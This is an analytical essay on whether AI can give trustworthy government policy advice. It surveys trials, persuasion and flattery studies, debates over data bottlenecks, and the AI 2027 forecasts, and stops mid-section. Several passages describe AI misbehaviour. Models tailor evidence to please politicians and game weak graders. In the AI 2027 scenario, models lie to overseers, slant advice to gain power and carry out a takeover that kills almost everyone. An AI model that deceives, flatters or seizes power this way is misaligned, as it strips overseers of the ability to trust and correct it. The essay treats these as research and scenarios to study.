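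A trial closer to policy advice was due to start in Sri Lanka in the autumn of 2026 and end in January 2028. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva et al., 2026) describes a plan to give 30 officials who draft policy documents an AI that searches government reports and evaluations, and to compare them with 30 who don't have it. With so few people, the trial can reliably detect only a large effect, one that would put the average official with the AI ahead of about three-quarters of those without it. It will mainly measure officials' attitudes and how they say they use evidence, so even a clear success wouldn't show whether the resulting policies were any better.

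Officials can also come to trust advice one piece at a time, if they can check its reasoning. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) recommends that policymakers treat whatever a model produces as unverified until they have compared it with the original sources. If the advice can be checked, the minister doesn't need the AI's track record, just as a mathematician doesn't need to trust the author of a proof. For the licence, officials could check each cited fact, rerun each calculation, and ask whether the conclusion follows. But they might still miss what the memo left out, such as the foreign company that makes waiting pointless. They would also need their own judgment about values and long-range forecasts, where there is nothing to look up. And checking takes time, so in a period of very fast change the officials could become the bottleneck.

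None of these methods is enough alone, but they have different weaknesses, so an adviser with a strong forecasting record, accurate estimates of unpublished trials and memos that hold up when checked would deserve some trust well before seven years. A government could start the long record now at almost no cost by asking an AI for a sealed recommendation on every major decision and opening it later. That wouldn't supply the missing outcomes, but it would stop people from remembering only the successes.

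### Trusting too early

People don't wait for a track record before they believe an adviser, and AI is very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' minds on ten British policy questions in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the questions, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved participants' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. Among participants who began by opposing the view, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

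The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems' messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against the AI that beat them. Accuracy hardly mattered, since participants' sense that their partner had made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were false.

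So a minister who is convinced by a conversation with an AI has learned very little about whether its advice was good. The AI's effect may be smaller in government, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade, the participants were volunteers in online surveys, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. But the fading would not help if the minister had already signed an irreversible licence. Limiting AI memos to one page might remove much of the advantage, though it would also remove detail that checkers need.

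Flattery is a different problem, because a flattering adviser tells people what they already think. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes a test in which a model answered two emails about whether the evidence favoured strong AI regulation. One came from the office of a centre-left German politician who supported it, and the other from the office of a centre-right politician who worried about its costs. Both offices asked for an evidence-based answer. The model told the first that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the second that it favoured caution, with medium confidence each time.

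AlgorithmWatch attributes this to changing the politician, but the emails also described different worries, so the wording may have mattered as much as the names. The organisation chose the example from a small set of tests, and in other cases the model's answer didn't change or the model pointed out that the question was slanted. Still, ministers with opposite views would each take such an answer as independent confirmation. Officials can at least detect this fault easily by sending the same question as if from opposite sides. If the assessment of the evidence changes, they know not to rely on it.

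### Trusting too late

Ignoring a good adviser also leads to mistakes. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time and the government ignores it throughout the seven-year test, the government will make about 14 more mistakes over 140 decisions than if it had followed the AI. Following an AI that was right only half the time would lead to about 14 more mistakes than following the human advisers. Because the two errors are equally large, a government that thought them equally likely would have no reason to wait for a statistical test before using the AI on decisions it could reverse. The 5 per cent threshold makes sense when wrongly trusting an adviser is much worse than wrongly ignoring one, as it may be with the licence.

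Some rules already favour caution regardless of the stakes. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but that departments forbid using them to generate answers to members of parliament or journalists. This keeps a person responsible for what the government says, which has some value even if AI would write better answers. People may also neglect a tool that works. In Los Angeles, caseworkers' use of the chatbot tended to decline over the 14-week pilot, although it had made their colleagues far more accurate in the trial.

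### Relying on AI before anyone has proof

Officials are already using AI without waiting for evidence that its advice can be trusted. Penta Group surveyed 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff, and Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27 per cent said AI informed their perspective on an issue, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. Six in ten used it at least daily. In Britain's 2025 civil service survey, 27 per cent of officials said AI saved them an hour or more a week, as did 57 per cent in the science department, according to HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*. The American question about perspective is more relevant here, because saving an hour on a summary is very different from taking advice on a treaty. Both surveys rely on self-reports.

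Officials' accounts of how they use AI can be incomplete. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said in an interview that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. According to Tech Policy Press' *A judicial wakeup call on government by AI*, a US court found that the Department of Government Efficiency had adopted ChatGPT's classifications, and the reasons it generated, to justify cancelling one grant after another. Officials there were relying on AI for both the decisions and the arguments for them.

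AlgorithmWatch gives the main reason to expect more of this, which is that governments have tight deadlines and too many complex subjects to deal with, and a chatbot gives a usable answer with very little effort. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, also warns that ministers may become attached to superficial points from a chatbot and make it harder for officials to give good advice. Governments can also mistake weak evidence for proof. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, warned in May that a single estimate of productivity gains can contribute to decisions to spend billions, as Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*. Faster AI progress would add to the pressure. A president with twenty minutes to answer an ultimatum will not insist on a seven-year record before using an AI adviser, especially if the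 other side is already using AI.

The lag argument assumes that people will have to rely on slow, unaided human judgment until the trust date. These habits suggest that they will instead rely partly on AI advice that nobody has properly tested. If that advice happens to be good, it will prevent much of the harm from the lag, even though no one could have known in advance that it was good. If it is only persuasive, the lag is more dangerous than the argument implies, because leaders will make the same mistakes with more confidence, and governments using the same few models may make them together.

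## Would automated AI researchers quickly produce good judgment in other fields?

Officials would not have to rely on untested AI advice for long if automated researchers could build them a good adviser within months. Many people in the field expect AI to become good at nearly everything soon after it automates its own research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, AI becomes "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task" within about a year of fully automating coding. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, though Fortune (2026) reports that he expects it to spread through society more slowly. Semafor quotes him as expecting that AI will soon be "better than humans at essentially everything".

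Neither prediction explains how an AI that is superb at AI research would become good at advising on the licence. The *AI 2027* team has offered two reasons to expect this. Long research projects demand planning and persistence, which other work also needs, and an AI that can learn from very few examples could quickly pick up the knowledge a new job requires. The team has acknowledged that it never thoroughly justified the step from AI research to other work.

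Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy centre GovAI, attacks the step in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). Reed's argument has five parts.

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example would not help, because for most tasks the relevant data does not exist.
4. Simulations cannot supply the data either.
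5. Broad ability must therefore wait until AI is at work throughout the economy.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in isolation to keep raising its benchmark scores without getting much better at work outside the lab. Tom Davidson, who worked with Eth on the estimates of a software intelligence explosion, examines the same objection in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He concludes that a lack of data would slow an explosion but not stop it.

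### Does skill need practice?

Reed's first premise draws on how developers improve models now. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, says an engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. If skills spread easily between tasks, one environment would fix many failures. Reed says that when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this challenge to Amodei, Amodei compared reinforcement learning now to language modeling at the time of GPT-2, an early model that learned many skills from varied text. On that view, skills will start to spread once the practice tasks are varied enough. Reed finds the comparison weak, and thinks AI companies would have shown better evidence by now if it were right.

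Davidson largely accepts the premise for trained models. A network trained on chess does not play Go well, and he doesn't expect the model that emerges from an intelligence explosion to be able to do every job at once. Experiments on transfer have had mixed results. Mule and colleagues' models lost most of their lead over GPT-5 when they judged research ideas outside their own field, but training on news forecasts made *OpenForecaster* better calibrated on science questions. Specific knowledge seems to need practice, while general habits, such as matching confidence to evidence, may carry over.

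### Commentary without the games

Reed argues that for most tasks, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. The card game Dominion, for example, has plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write persuasively about the game but, according to Reed, is not great at playing it, because its training rewarded advice that looks good over strategies that win. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

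Policy advice fits this description well. Archives contain many speeches, memoirs and editorials about past decisions, but they rarely show everything an adviser knew at the time, which options the adviser rejected, and why.

Davidson replies that people could create the missing records quickly. If a thousand people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience of that job. For a job that only one person does, an AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

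This is a good answer for accountancy, where a recording of a month's work would usually show whether the accounts balanced. Four months of recordings from a ministry might contain one decision like the one on the licence, and the recordings would end years before anyone knew how it turned out. An AI could learn from the recordings how officials argue and what they read, but not which officials gave good advice. Many ministries would also refuse to be filmed.

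Companies may refuse too, since their data often keeps competitors away. Davidson expects AI companies to pay well for it, or to build each customer a private model that nobody else can use. He also gives an example where a bargain fails even though everyone could gain from it. In the sandwich industry, three firms supply bread, butter and cheese, and each makes $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would make $9 a year. If only two sold, it would make $5, and the third firm could take $4 of that because everyone would still need it. The two sellers would then have $1 between them, half of what they made before, so nobody wants to be among the first to sell.

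A government could avoid the bargaining by training a private adviser on its own files, but those files would still contain few decisions with known results.

### Learning from few examples

The usual reply to a shortage of data is that AI could learn more from the data it has. Reed doubts that this has happened much so far, because he thinks most efficiency gains have come from better data, not better algorithms. Nathan Lambert's *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects, similarly calls data research the foundation of algorithmic progress, and Davidson agrees that data quality may explain a large part of the gains. Reed's more basic objection is that no amount of efficiency helps when there is nothing to learn from. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, making AI good at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

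Davidson's case rests on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trains it. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go. Engineers designed the Transformer, the architecture of today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Automated researchers would therefore only have to find an algorithm that learns new work from few examples, without knowing how to advise a minister themselves. People learn this way, which shows that it is possible. Today's language models train on at least 100,000 times more text than a person ever processes, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* in the publication Transformer.

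Davidson would develop such an algorithm on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones to check that it works widely. An algorithm developed on coding and maths might have to learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and a clumsy government computer system. Reed doubts that researchers inside a data centre could tell a good general learner from a bad one without a varied set of real problems, such as evolution had. But human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people can still learn string theory. Davidson has the stronger argument, because developers can already test algorithms on a huge variety of digital tasks and choose the ones that transfer best.

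The example of good human advisers also counts against Reed's claim that the data does not exist. The best advisers learned their judgment mostly from history, a few dozen decisions they saw up close, and conversations with older colleagues. The lag argument is only about when AI will match these people. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could match them if it had the same material, and much of that is already in print. The conversations are not, so the AI might need some time inside a government before it was as good.

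Better learning would also get more out of the historical record, but it could not add more arms-control treaties or pandemics to it. An efficient learner might draw better lessons from each case than a historian does, though with a limited number of cases, those lessons might still come from coincidences.

Davidson's most promising route could make the adviser harder to trust. He expects AI will need to learn on the job by building up notes in "neuralese", internal representations that are not in words. If the adviser reasoned in neuralese, officials could no longer check its reasoning step by step, which is one of the few ways to trust advice without a long record. An adviser that kept learning would also keep changing, so its past record would be weaker evidence about its current advice.

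The timing depends on whether AI can automate research before it learns efficiently. Davidson thinks it can, because large numbers of fast copies would make up for slow learning, at least at first. He expects a "paradigm tax" soon afterwards. AI learned today's methods from millions of human-written posts and programs, but it will have no such library for the new methods it invents, so its research skill may drop. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that the tax might be high enough to rule out an accelerating explosion until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. In that case, by the time the explosion began, AI would already have the learning efficiency that Davidson thinks makes it quick to train for other work, and the lag would be short.

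### Practice in a simulated world

Reed's fourth premise has two parts. The first is that automated researchers couldn't tell whether they were succeeding at a task they did not understand. His example is SWE-bench, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. If an AI company wanted its next model to be good at winning the American presidency, its researchers would have only a test of that skill, and no way to tell whether the test measured it.

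Inflated scores can still track real improvement, though. Suppose a model's pass rate rises from 40 to 80 per cent and maintainers reject half of the passes each time. The share of solutions they would merge then rises from 20 to 40 per cent, so the score correctly shows that the model's skill doubled. Reed would be right if the rejected share grew as fast as the pass rate, as happened when Mahmoud and colleagues trained models against a weak grader. A company can ask maintainers to check code, but nobody can do the same for a simulated licence decision, so a company could raise its scores there for years without finding out that they no longer tracked skill.

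The second part, which Reed calls more speculative, is that some data does not exist until people act. For example, buyers' preferences become known only when millions of them choose, so even a very intelligent simulator could not work them out in advance. Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a complicated board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but about five minutes into the game, his plans no longer predict anything.

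Board games are an odd choice for this point because they are among the easiest things to simulate. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, and an AI could do something similar with Dominion or Twilight Imperium, although it would learn to beat copies of itself more reliably than it would learn to beat Reed's friends. The examples do show that reading about a game is a poor substitute for playing it. Self-driving cars better support Reed's claim about the world. According to Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that developers followed a similar path to AlphaZero's, but that it took decades instead of hours because of safety and practical limits on each round of learning.

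Davidson answers that automated researchers would have plenty of information about the real world from the internet, paid experts and companies that already use AI. They could build simulated tasks that resemble real ones, then check them against a few real cases. He also notes that people can often set and mark a problem they couldn't solve themselves. Such practice environments are slow to build today. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs makes them for leading AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends on scarce experts and that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

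Reed's fourth premise is his strongest when applied to strategic judgment. Developers could simulate thousands of licence decisions, but the rival governments, criminals and voters in them would behave as the simulator's designers expected. An adviser trained on these simulations would be well prepared only if the designers' assumptions were right, and nobody would find out which were wrong until people had followed its advice.

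### If broad ability has to wait

Reed's conclusion that broad ability must wait for deployment rests partly on how much time he expects small delays to add. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, the first months of recordings would probably fail to teach an AI the job, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer. He expects such delays to stretch an AI takeoff by several years. Davidson would be surprised if missing data more than doubled the length of the software explosion. In his example, it lengthens a five-month explosion to seven and a half months, and progress still accelerates. He then guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

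Davidson's argument about "competitive industries" relies on competition to overcome reluctance to use AI, since a firm that refuses will lose to one that doesn't. But a regulator has no rival that will take over its work if it is slow. Rival countries do put pressure on each other, but they are more likely to copy each other's weapons than procedures for giving advice.

If Reed is right, the interval between automated research and trustworthy advice would be long, which supports premise 3. But the interval would also be less dangerous. Insect-sized drones and new medicines would also have to wait for real-world data, so the world would not go through a century of progress in a decade, and fewer decisions would be urgent. Reed says this would be great news. If Davidson is right, good advice could come within a year or two, but most of the decisions that need it would come in that time too.

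The lag would do the most harm if some fields followed Davidson's account and others followed Reed's. Cyberattacks plausibly belong to the first group, because an AI can practise them on computers and see at once whether they worked. Persuasion may too, since developers can measure whether people changed their minds after a conversation. Advice on how to regulate either belongs to the second group. Automated research could then produce dangerous abilities within months, while judgment about them improved only as fast as real-world results arrived.

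### Who would pay for better judgment?

Even if automated researchers could build a good AI adviser, companies would have to assign them the work. Davidson expects developers to train AI during an intelligence explosion mainly on AI research and on nearby skills such as maths and cybersecurity. Companies have an incentive to do this because better coding helps them build their next model sooner, so the benefit compounds. Reed notes that Anthropic gains from using its own coding tools. A better policy adviser would bring in some revenue but would hardly speed up the next training run.

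An AI policy adviser is also difficult to sell on the quality of its advice. A customer can test a coding agent in an afternoon, but a government would need years to discover which of two advisers was better. A company that built the better one could not prove it, so it could not charge much more. Customers would choose based on price and how convincing the memos sounded, so companies would have more reason to improve those than the advice itself.

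The available figures suggest a large difference in spending. Transformer reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Mercor, a marketplace that supplies them with expert workers, reportedly had annualized sales of about $2 billion by mid-2026, though Davidson warns that such totals include other customers and less skilled work. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models to train its AI. By comparison, the four startups beaten by Jeffrey Liang's forecasting bot had raised a combined total of more than $15 million.

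That comparison leaves out a lot. xAI and Google DeepMind have both entered systems in ForecastBench, and they don't publish what they spend on them. Traders also have a reason to pay for forecasts, because a forecaster that beats the market earns money directly. But these profits may not last, since Preseen's developer said the easy money had gone. Traders also profit from forecasting prices, elections and sport over the next few months, which AI already does well, but not from knowing what would have happened if a government had refused a licence.

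Companies may want strategic judgment for themselves, which is the best reason to expect them to invest in it. An AI company has to choose which products to build and predict how a regulator will respond to a release and whether a rival is about to overtake it. It would value a good AI adviser on those questions as much as a minister would. But it could use the adviser privately for some time before selling it, and officials would then be negotiating with a company that had better advice than they did.

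### Building the tools first

One response is to fund decision tools before the market does. *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* argues that as AI makes everything easier to build, decisions about what to build first should depend more on a project's value and less on its difficulty. Its priorities include tools for finding agreements that benefit all sides and for "structured transparency". It also acknowledges that career incentives reward visible progress on established measures, which is why judgment has been neglected.

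Forecasting is the easiest tool to speed up, because developers can score it. A funder could pay for long-range questions, conditional questions about the effects of policies, and tests on unpublished randomised trials, none of which traders have much reason to pay for. The main objection to funding this work is that much of it would soon be out of date. If Davidson is right, an adviser that took a team two years to build might be worse than one that automated researchers could make in a week. Better tools also might not go to people who would use them well, and forecasts of how a rival will react are just as useful to a government planning a surprise attack.

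The first objection has less force against work that must be done at a particular time. No future AI can go back to 2026 and record what a ministry knew when it made a decision and what its advisers expected to happen. If officials recorded this now, with probabilities, later systems would have some of the practice data that Reed says is missing, and a record for judging human advisers. Keeping these records would cost little, but few officials would want a file of their mistakes that a court or journalist might one day obtain.

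### Slowing the researchers down

Governments and companies could slow down research automation instead of speeding up judgment. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve AI's abilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the danger if people used it to make AI safer (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He proposed starting with outside evaluators inside each company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then holding talks with authoritarian governments.

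His aim was safer AI. The effect of a slowdown on the lag depends on what is holding back trustworthy advice. Suppose that at the current pace AI will automate research in two years and become a trusted adviser in six, a lag of four years. A two-year slowdown would delay automated research until four years from now. If people are mainly waiting for long-range forecasts to resolve, AI would still become a trusted adviser in six years, and the lag would fall to two. If the adviser mainly needs a stronger model, the slowdown would delay trust by two years as well, and the lag would stay at four. The effect is probably somewhere in between, since AI already forecasts well over short periods but nobody has had time to see how it does over long ones.

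A slowdown after AI has automated research would help in another way. The interval before officials had advice they could trust might last just as long, but technology would change less during it, so they would face fewer decisions without that advice.

In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a compulsory wait before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that 14 days is absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI was improving itself. On that assumption, Anthropic's rule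 would add 84 days and the proposed law 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year Amodei asked for. Both figures are upper limits, because the previous model could continue the research during each wait.

A 14-day wait adds at most 8 per cent to a six-month development cycle but almost half to a one-month cycle, so the rule would have the largest proportional effect in an intelligence explosion. A 90-day wait would also be useful for testing judgment. A company could give each new model short-range forecasting questions and score most of the answers before the model began work on its successor, whereas in 14 days it could score very few.

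The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He believes making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe, but the length of the delay also determines which tests of an adviser are possible. A year or two would be enough to score forecasts made a year ahead, while a seven-year record of major decisions would need the kind of delay Lifland wants.

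## When does good AI advice arrive in published scenarios of rapid AI progress?

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long to delay AI research. The right length depends partly on how soon good AI advice would follow automated research without a delay. Some forecasters have put dates on both events. The best-known forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story told in monthly instalments about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

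The team set the story in 2027 because it was their single most likely year for AI that can do almost everything, though their medians were later. For AI that outperforms the best human coders, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, which is a lower standard than expecting it to happen. The order and spacing of events are more useful for the lag argument than the dates.

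### OpenBrain's 2027

By January 2027, OpenBrain's AI, Agent-2, has tripled the speed of the company's algorithmic progress. It is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a scientist at OpenBrain's 25th percentile. In February, China steals a copy of Agent-2. A staffer drafts a memo for the President with options that range from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. The President takes the advice of technology executives, who oppose nationalisation.

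Agent-3, which appears in March, can do any coding task as well as OpenBrain's best engineer, and does it faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but its progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, partly because faster coding brings diminishing returns. Agent-3's research taste is also still weak, since feedback on it takes longer and there is less training data. OpenBrain responds by building practice environments in which a thousand copies work together on a research problem and score higher for more impressive results.

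OpenBrain can train Agent-3 to be honest only where researchers can tell honest answers from dishonest ones, such as on well-defined machine-learning tasks, where it passes honesty tests. On philosophical questions, it tells people what they want to hear. On politics, it repeats the median view of news sources and educated elites unless it knows the user disagrees.

AI advice first appears in June, two months before AI can do all of OpenBrain's research. Agent-3 suggests how the company should divide its resources and manage its relationship with the government. Staff are sceptical at first, but they rely on it more as it builds a strong record on short-term decisions. It is less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate, because it still flatters people, and it is "not yet superhuman".

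The Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do every cognitive task in AI research at least as well as the best human, arrives in August. That month, American officials plan how to seize data centres from OpenBrain's competitors and attack Chinese ones, and diplomats consider an arms-control treaty. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is working against the company, and in October someone leaks the team's memo about these signs. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee has no AI it can safely consult, because Agent-4 is the suspect and Agent-3 tends to say what people want to hear. The committee votes 6–4, and the story has a separate ending for each result.

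### Advice in the two endings

In the ending of *AI 2027* where the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By November, Agent-5 is far better than any person at AI research, and it can quickly teach itself to exceed the top experts in other fields. By December, cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it directly, and most do so for hours every day. Agent-5 gives better advice than any human could, but slants it to gain power. By mid-2028, officials almost always accept its recommendations. People trust AI more with each week that passes without a disaster, until Agent-5's successor kills almost everyone in 2030.

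In this scenario, AI gives excellent advice three or four months after research is automated, but its advice never becomes trustworthy. A long record of decisions would not have exposed the problem, because an adviser waiting for a chance to act against people has every reason to give good advice while they are testing it. Agent-5 would therefore easily pass the seven-year test.

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who expose Agent-4's lies, and the company shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English so that people can follow its thinking. As a result, it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-2, which follows in January 2028, is honest, and people can still follow its reasoning. In February, Safer-3 is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and *AI 2027* describes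 it as "superhuman at offering advice". OpenBrain's chief executive consults it on most decisions, and the President asks it about geopolitics. In this ending, good advice arrives about six months after the Superhuman AI Researcher.

People can't fully follow Safer-3's reasoning, but Safer-2 can, and people could read Safer-2's reasoning. Trust in Safer-3 therefore doesn't depend on a long record. If this worked in reality, it could bring the trust date much closer. But it would show only that the adviser was honest, and an honest adviser could still be wrong about the consequences of refusing a licence. The team also says that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment.

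Even superhuman advice doesn't guarantee a good decision. In AI 2027, Safer-3 gives the President three strategies: hold back and let China get ahead, race to defeat it, or make a deal. After consulting his advisers and the committee, he chooses to race, and the two countries reach a deal only in July. According to the scenario's summary, the AI also gives the committee "extremely good advice to further their own goals", which may differ from the public's. China's leaders have come to trust their own system, DeepCent-2, which is lying to them. American diplomats offer a test that would expose it, but the Chinese have older models run the test in their own data centres, where DeepCent-2 may control security, and DeepCent-2 passes.

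### Why good advice follows within months

The team estimated the time between milestones by guessing how long each advance would take if only people worked on AI software, then adjusting for how much AI would speed up that work. For example, if people would need eight years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that surpassed people at everything, and AI made the work 25 times faster, it would take less than four months.

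This calculation treats good judgment as a product of software research. If two of the eight years were spent waiting to see how policies turned out, AI could shorten only the other six, to about three months, and the total would be about two years and three months. The team thinks the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so the interval from August to December could last anywhere from under a month to 20 months.

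The story gives two reasons to expect ability to spread beyond research. First, OpenBrain's models become good enough at judging subjective work that the company can train on it almost as it trains on code. Second, the models learn more efficiently, until Agent-4 needs only about 4,000 times as much computing as a human brain. But when Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with AI graders, the models learned to earn undeserved credit, so OpenBrain's graders would have to be much better than those. Reed would reject the second reason because most tasks offer little data to learn from.

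### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these estimates with the AI Futures Model, the simulation that places research taste on a bell curve. Four of its milestones matter here.

1. An Automated Coder can replace a company's whole coding staff. Using 5 per cent of the company's computing power, it would be as productive as human coders working without AI.
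2. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the company's best researcher in research taste, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
3. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.
4. Artificial superintelligence is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

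The model's closest milestone to the quality date for advice is TED-AI, an AI that could automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. But ministers' advisers hold a tiny fraction of remote jobs, so an AI could meet this definition without being able to do any of theirs. Three months is also far too short to find out whether advice on the licence was good.

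The test could also be too strict. TED-AI marks the point when AI has mastered nearly everything, and some skills will come much earlier. AI forecasters already match the best people on short-range questions, years before TED-AI arrives in most of these forecasts. If policy advice is one of the easier skills, the quality date could come before AI research is automated, and the model would not show it.

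The order of the milestones is partly a matter of definition. An AI that matched top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would almost certainly match top AI researchers too, so TED-AI can hardly come before the Superhuman AI Researcher. To estimate the gap between them, the model converts research ability into general ability, a step the AI Futures Project calls "very rough". The simulation is not evidence that good advice lags behind automated research, because its makers assumed that order.

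Kokotajlo gives an informal reason to expect AI to automate research first and gain other skills soon after. He thinks today's AI may be unable to learn continually on the job or to learn efficiently from little data. He doubts that AI needs either ability to automate research, since companies could compensate with many more practice tasks and experience pooled from every running copy. Automated research would then soon find better methods. Davidson makes a similar argument.

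### How long the interval lasts

Lifland gives a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60 per cent chance that it will arrive within three years, so his median is roughly two years. The lag argument concerns a shorter interval, which starts later, when research is automated, and ends earlier, when AI matches top experts.

These figures are partly Lifland's own judgment. The simulation gave 26 and 43 per cent, but Lifland raised both because the simulation leaves out automated work on chips and factories, and because companies with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs less computing power. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment.

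The two forecasters differ mostly over one setting, how quickly AI's research taste improves. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland says that getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes one year with Kokotajlo's settings, and 1.75 years if only the research taste setting is changed to Lifland's own value. A guess about research taste therefore has a large effect on when AI is forecast to give good advice about treaties, although nobody has shown that the two skills are related.

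Lifland puts the remaining 40 per cent of his probability on more than three years. In some simulations the intelligence explosion stalls and superintelligence arrives only after companies get more computing power, so good advice could lag automated research by many years. The AI Futures Model also predicts a slower median takeoff than the model behind *AI 2027*, and gives only a 38 per cent chance of one as fast as the older model's median. A gap of a few months between research automation and superhuman advice is therefore towards the fast end of what the same team now expects.

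### The dates move closer

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and reported that Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). METR's newer time horizons showed faster growth, and both now expected horizons to double about every four months, down from 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

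Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half closer, although almost all the new evidence was about coding. The forecasters had no separate evidence that AI was getting better at the other skills, so their expected interval between coding and general ability hardly changed.

Kokotajlo bases a second estimate on the pace of real events, which he thinks is about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. The superhuman coder appears in the story in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace it would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028, and the six months between the superhuman researcher and good advice would become nine. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly closer again after adding evidence on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coders.

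Another forecaster, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reports views close to Lifland's but expects a longer interval, with the Automated Coder arriving sooner and TED-AI later. The commenter says these views "aren't that stable on reflection".

### A model that ends with automated research

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa thinks it is too sensitive to some of them. Changing the one that controls whether time horizons get easier to double as they grow could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a model with eight parameters in about fifteen hours and described it in February 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

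The model calculates research output (R) from human labour (L), computing power (C) and the share of research tasks that AI can do (f).

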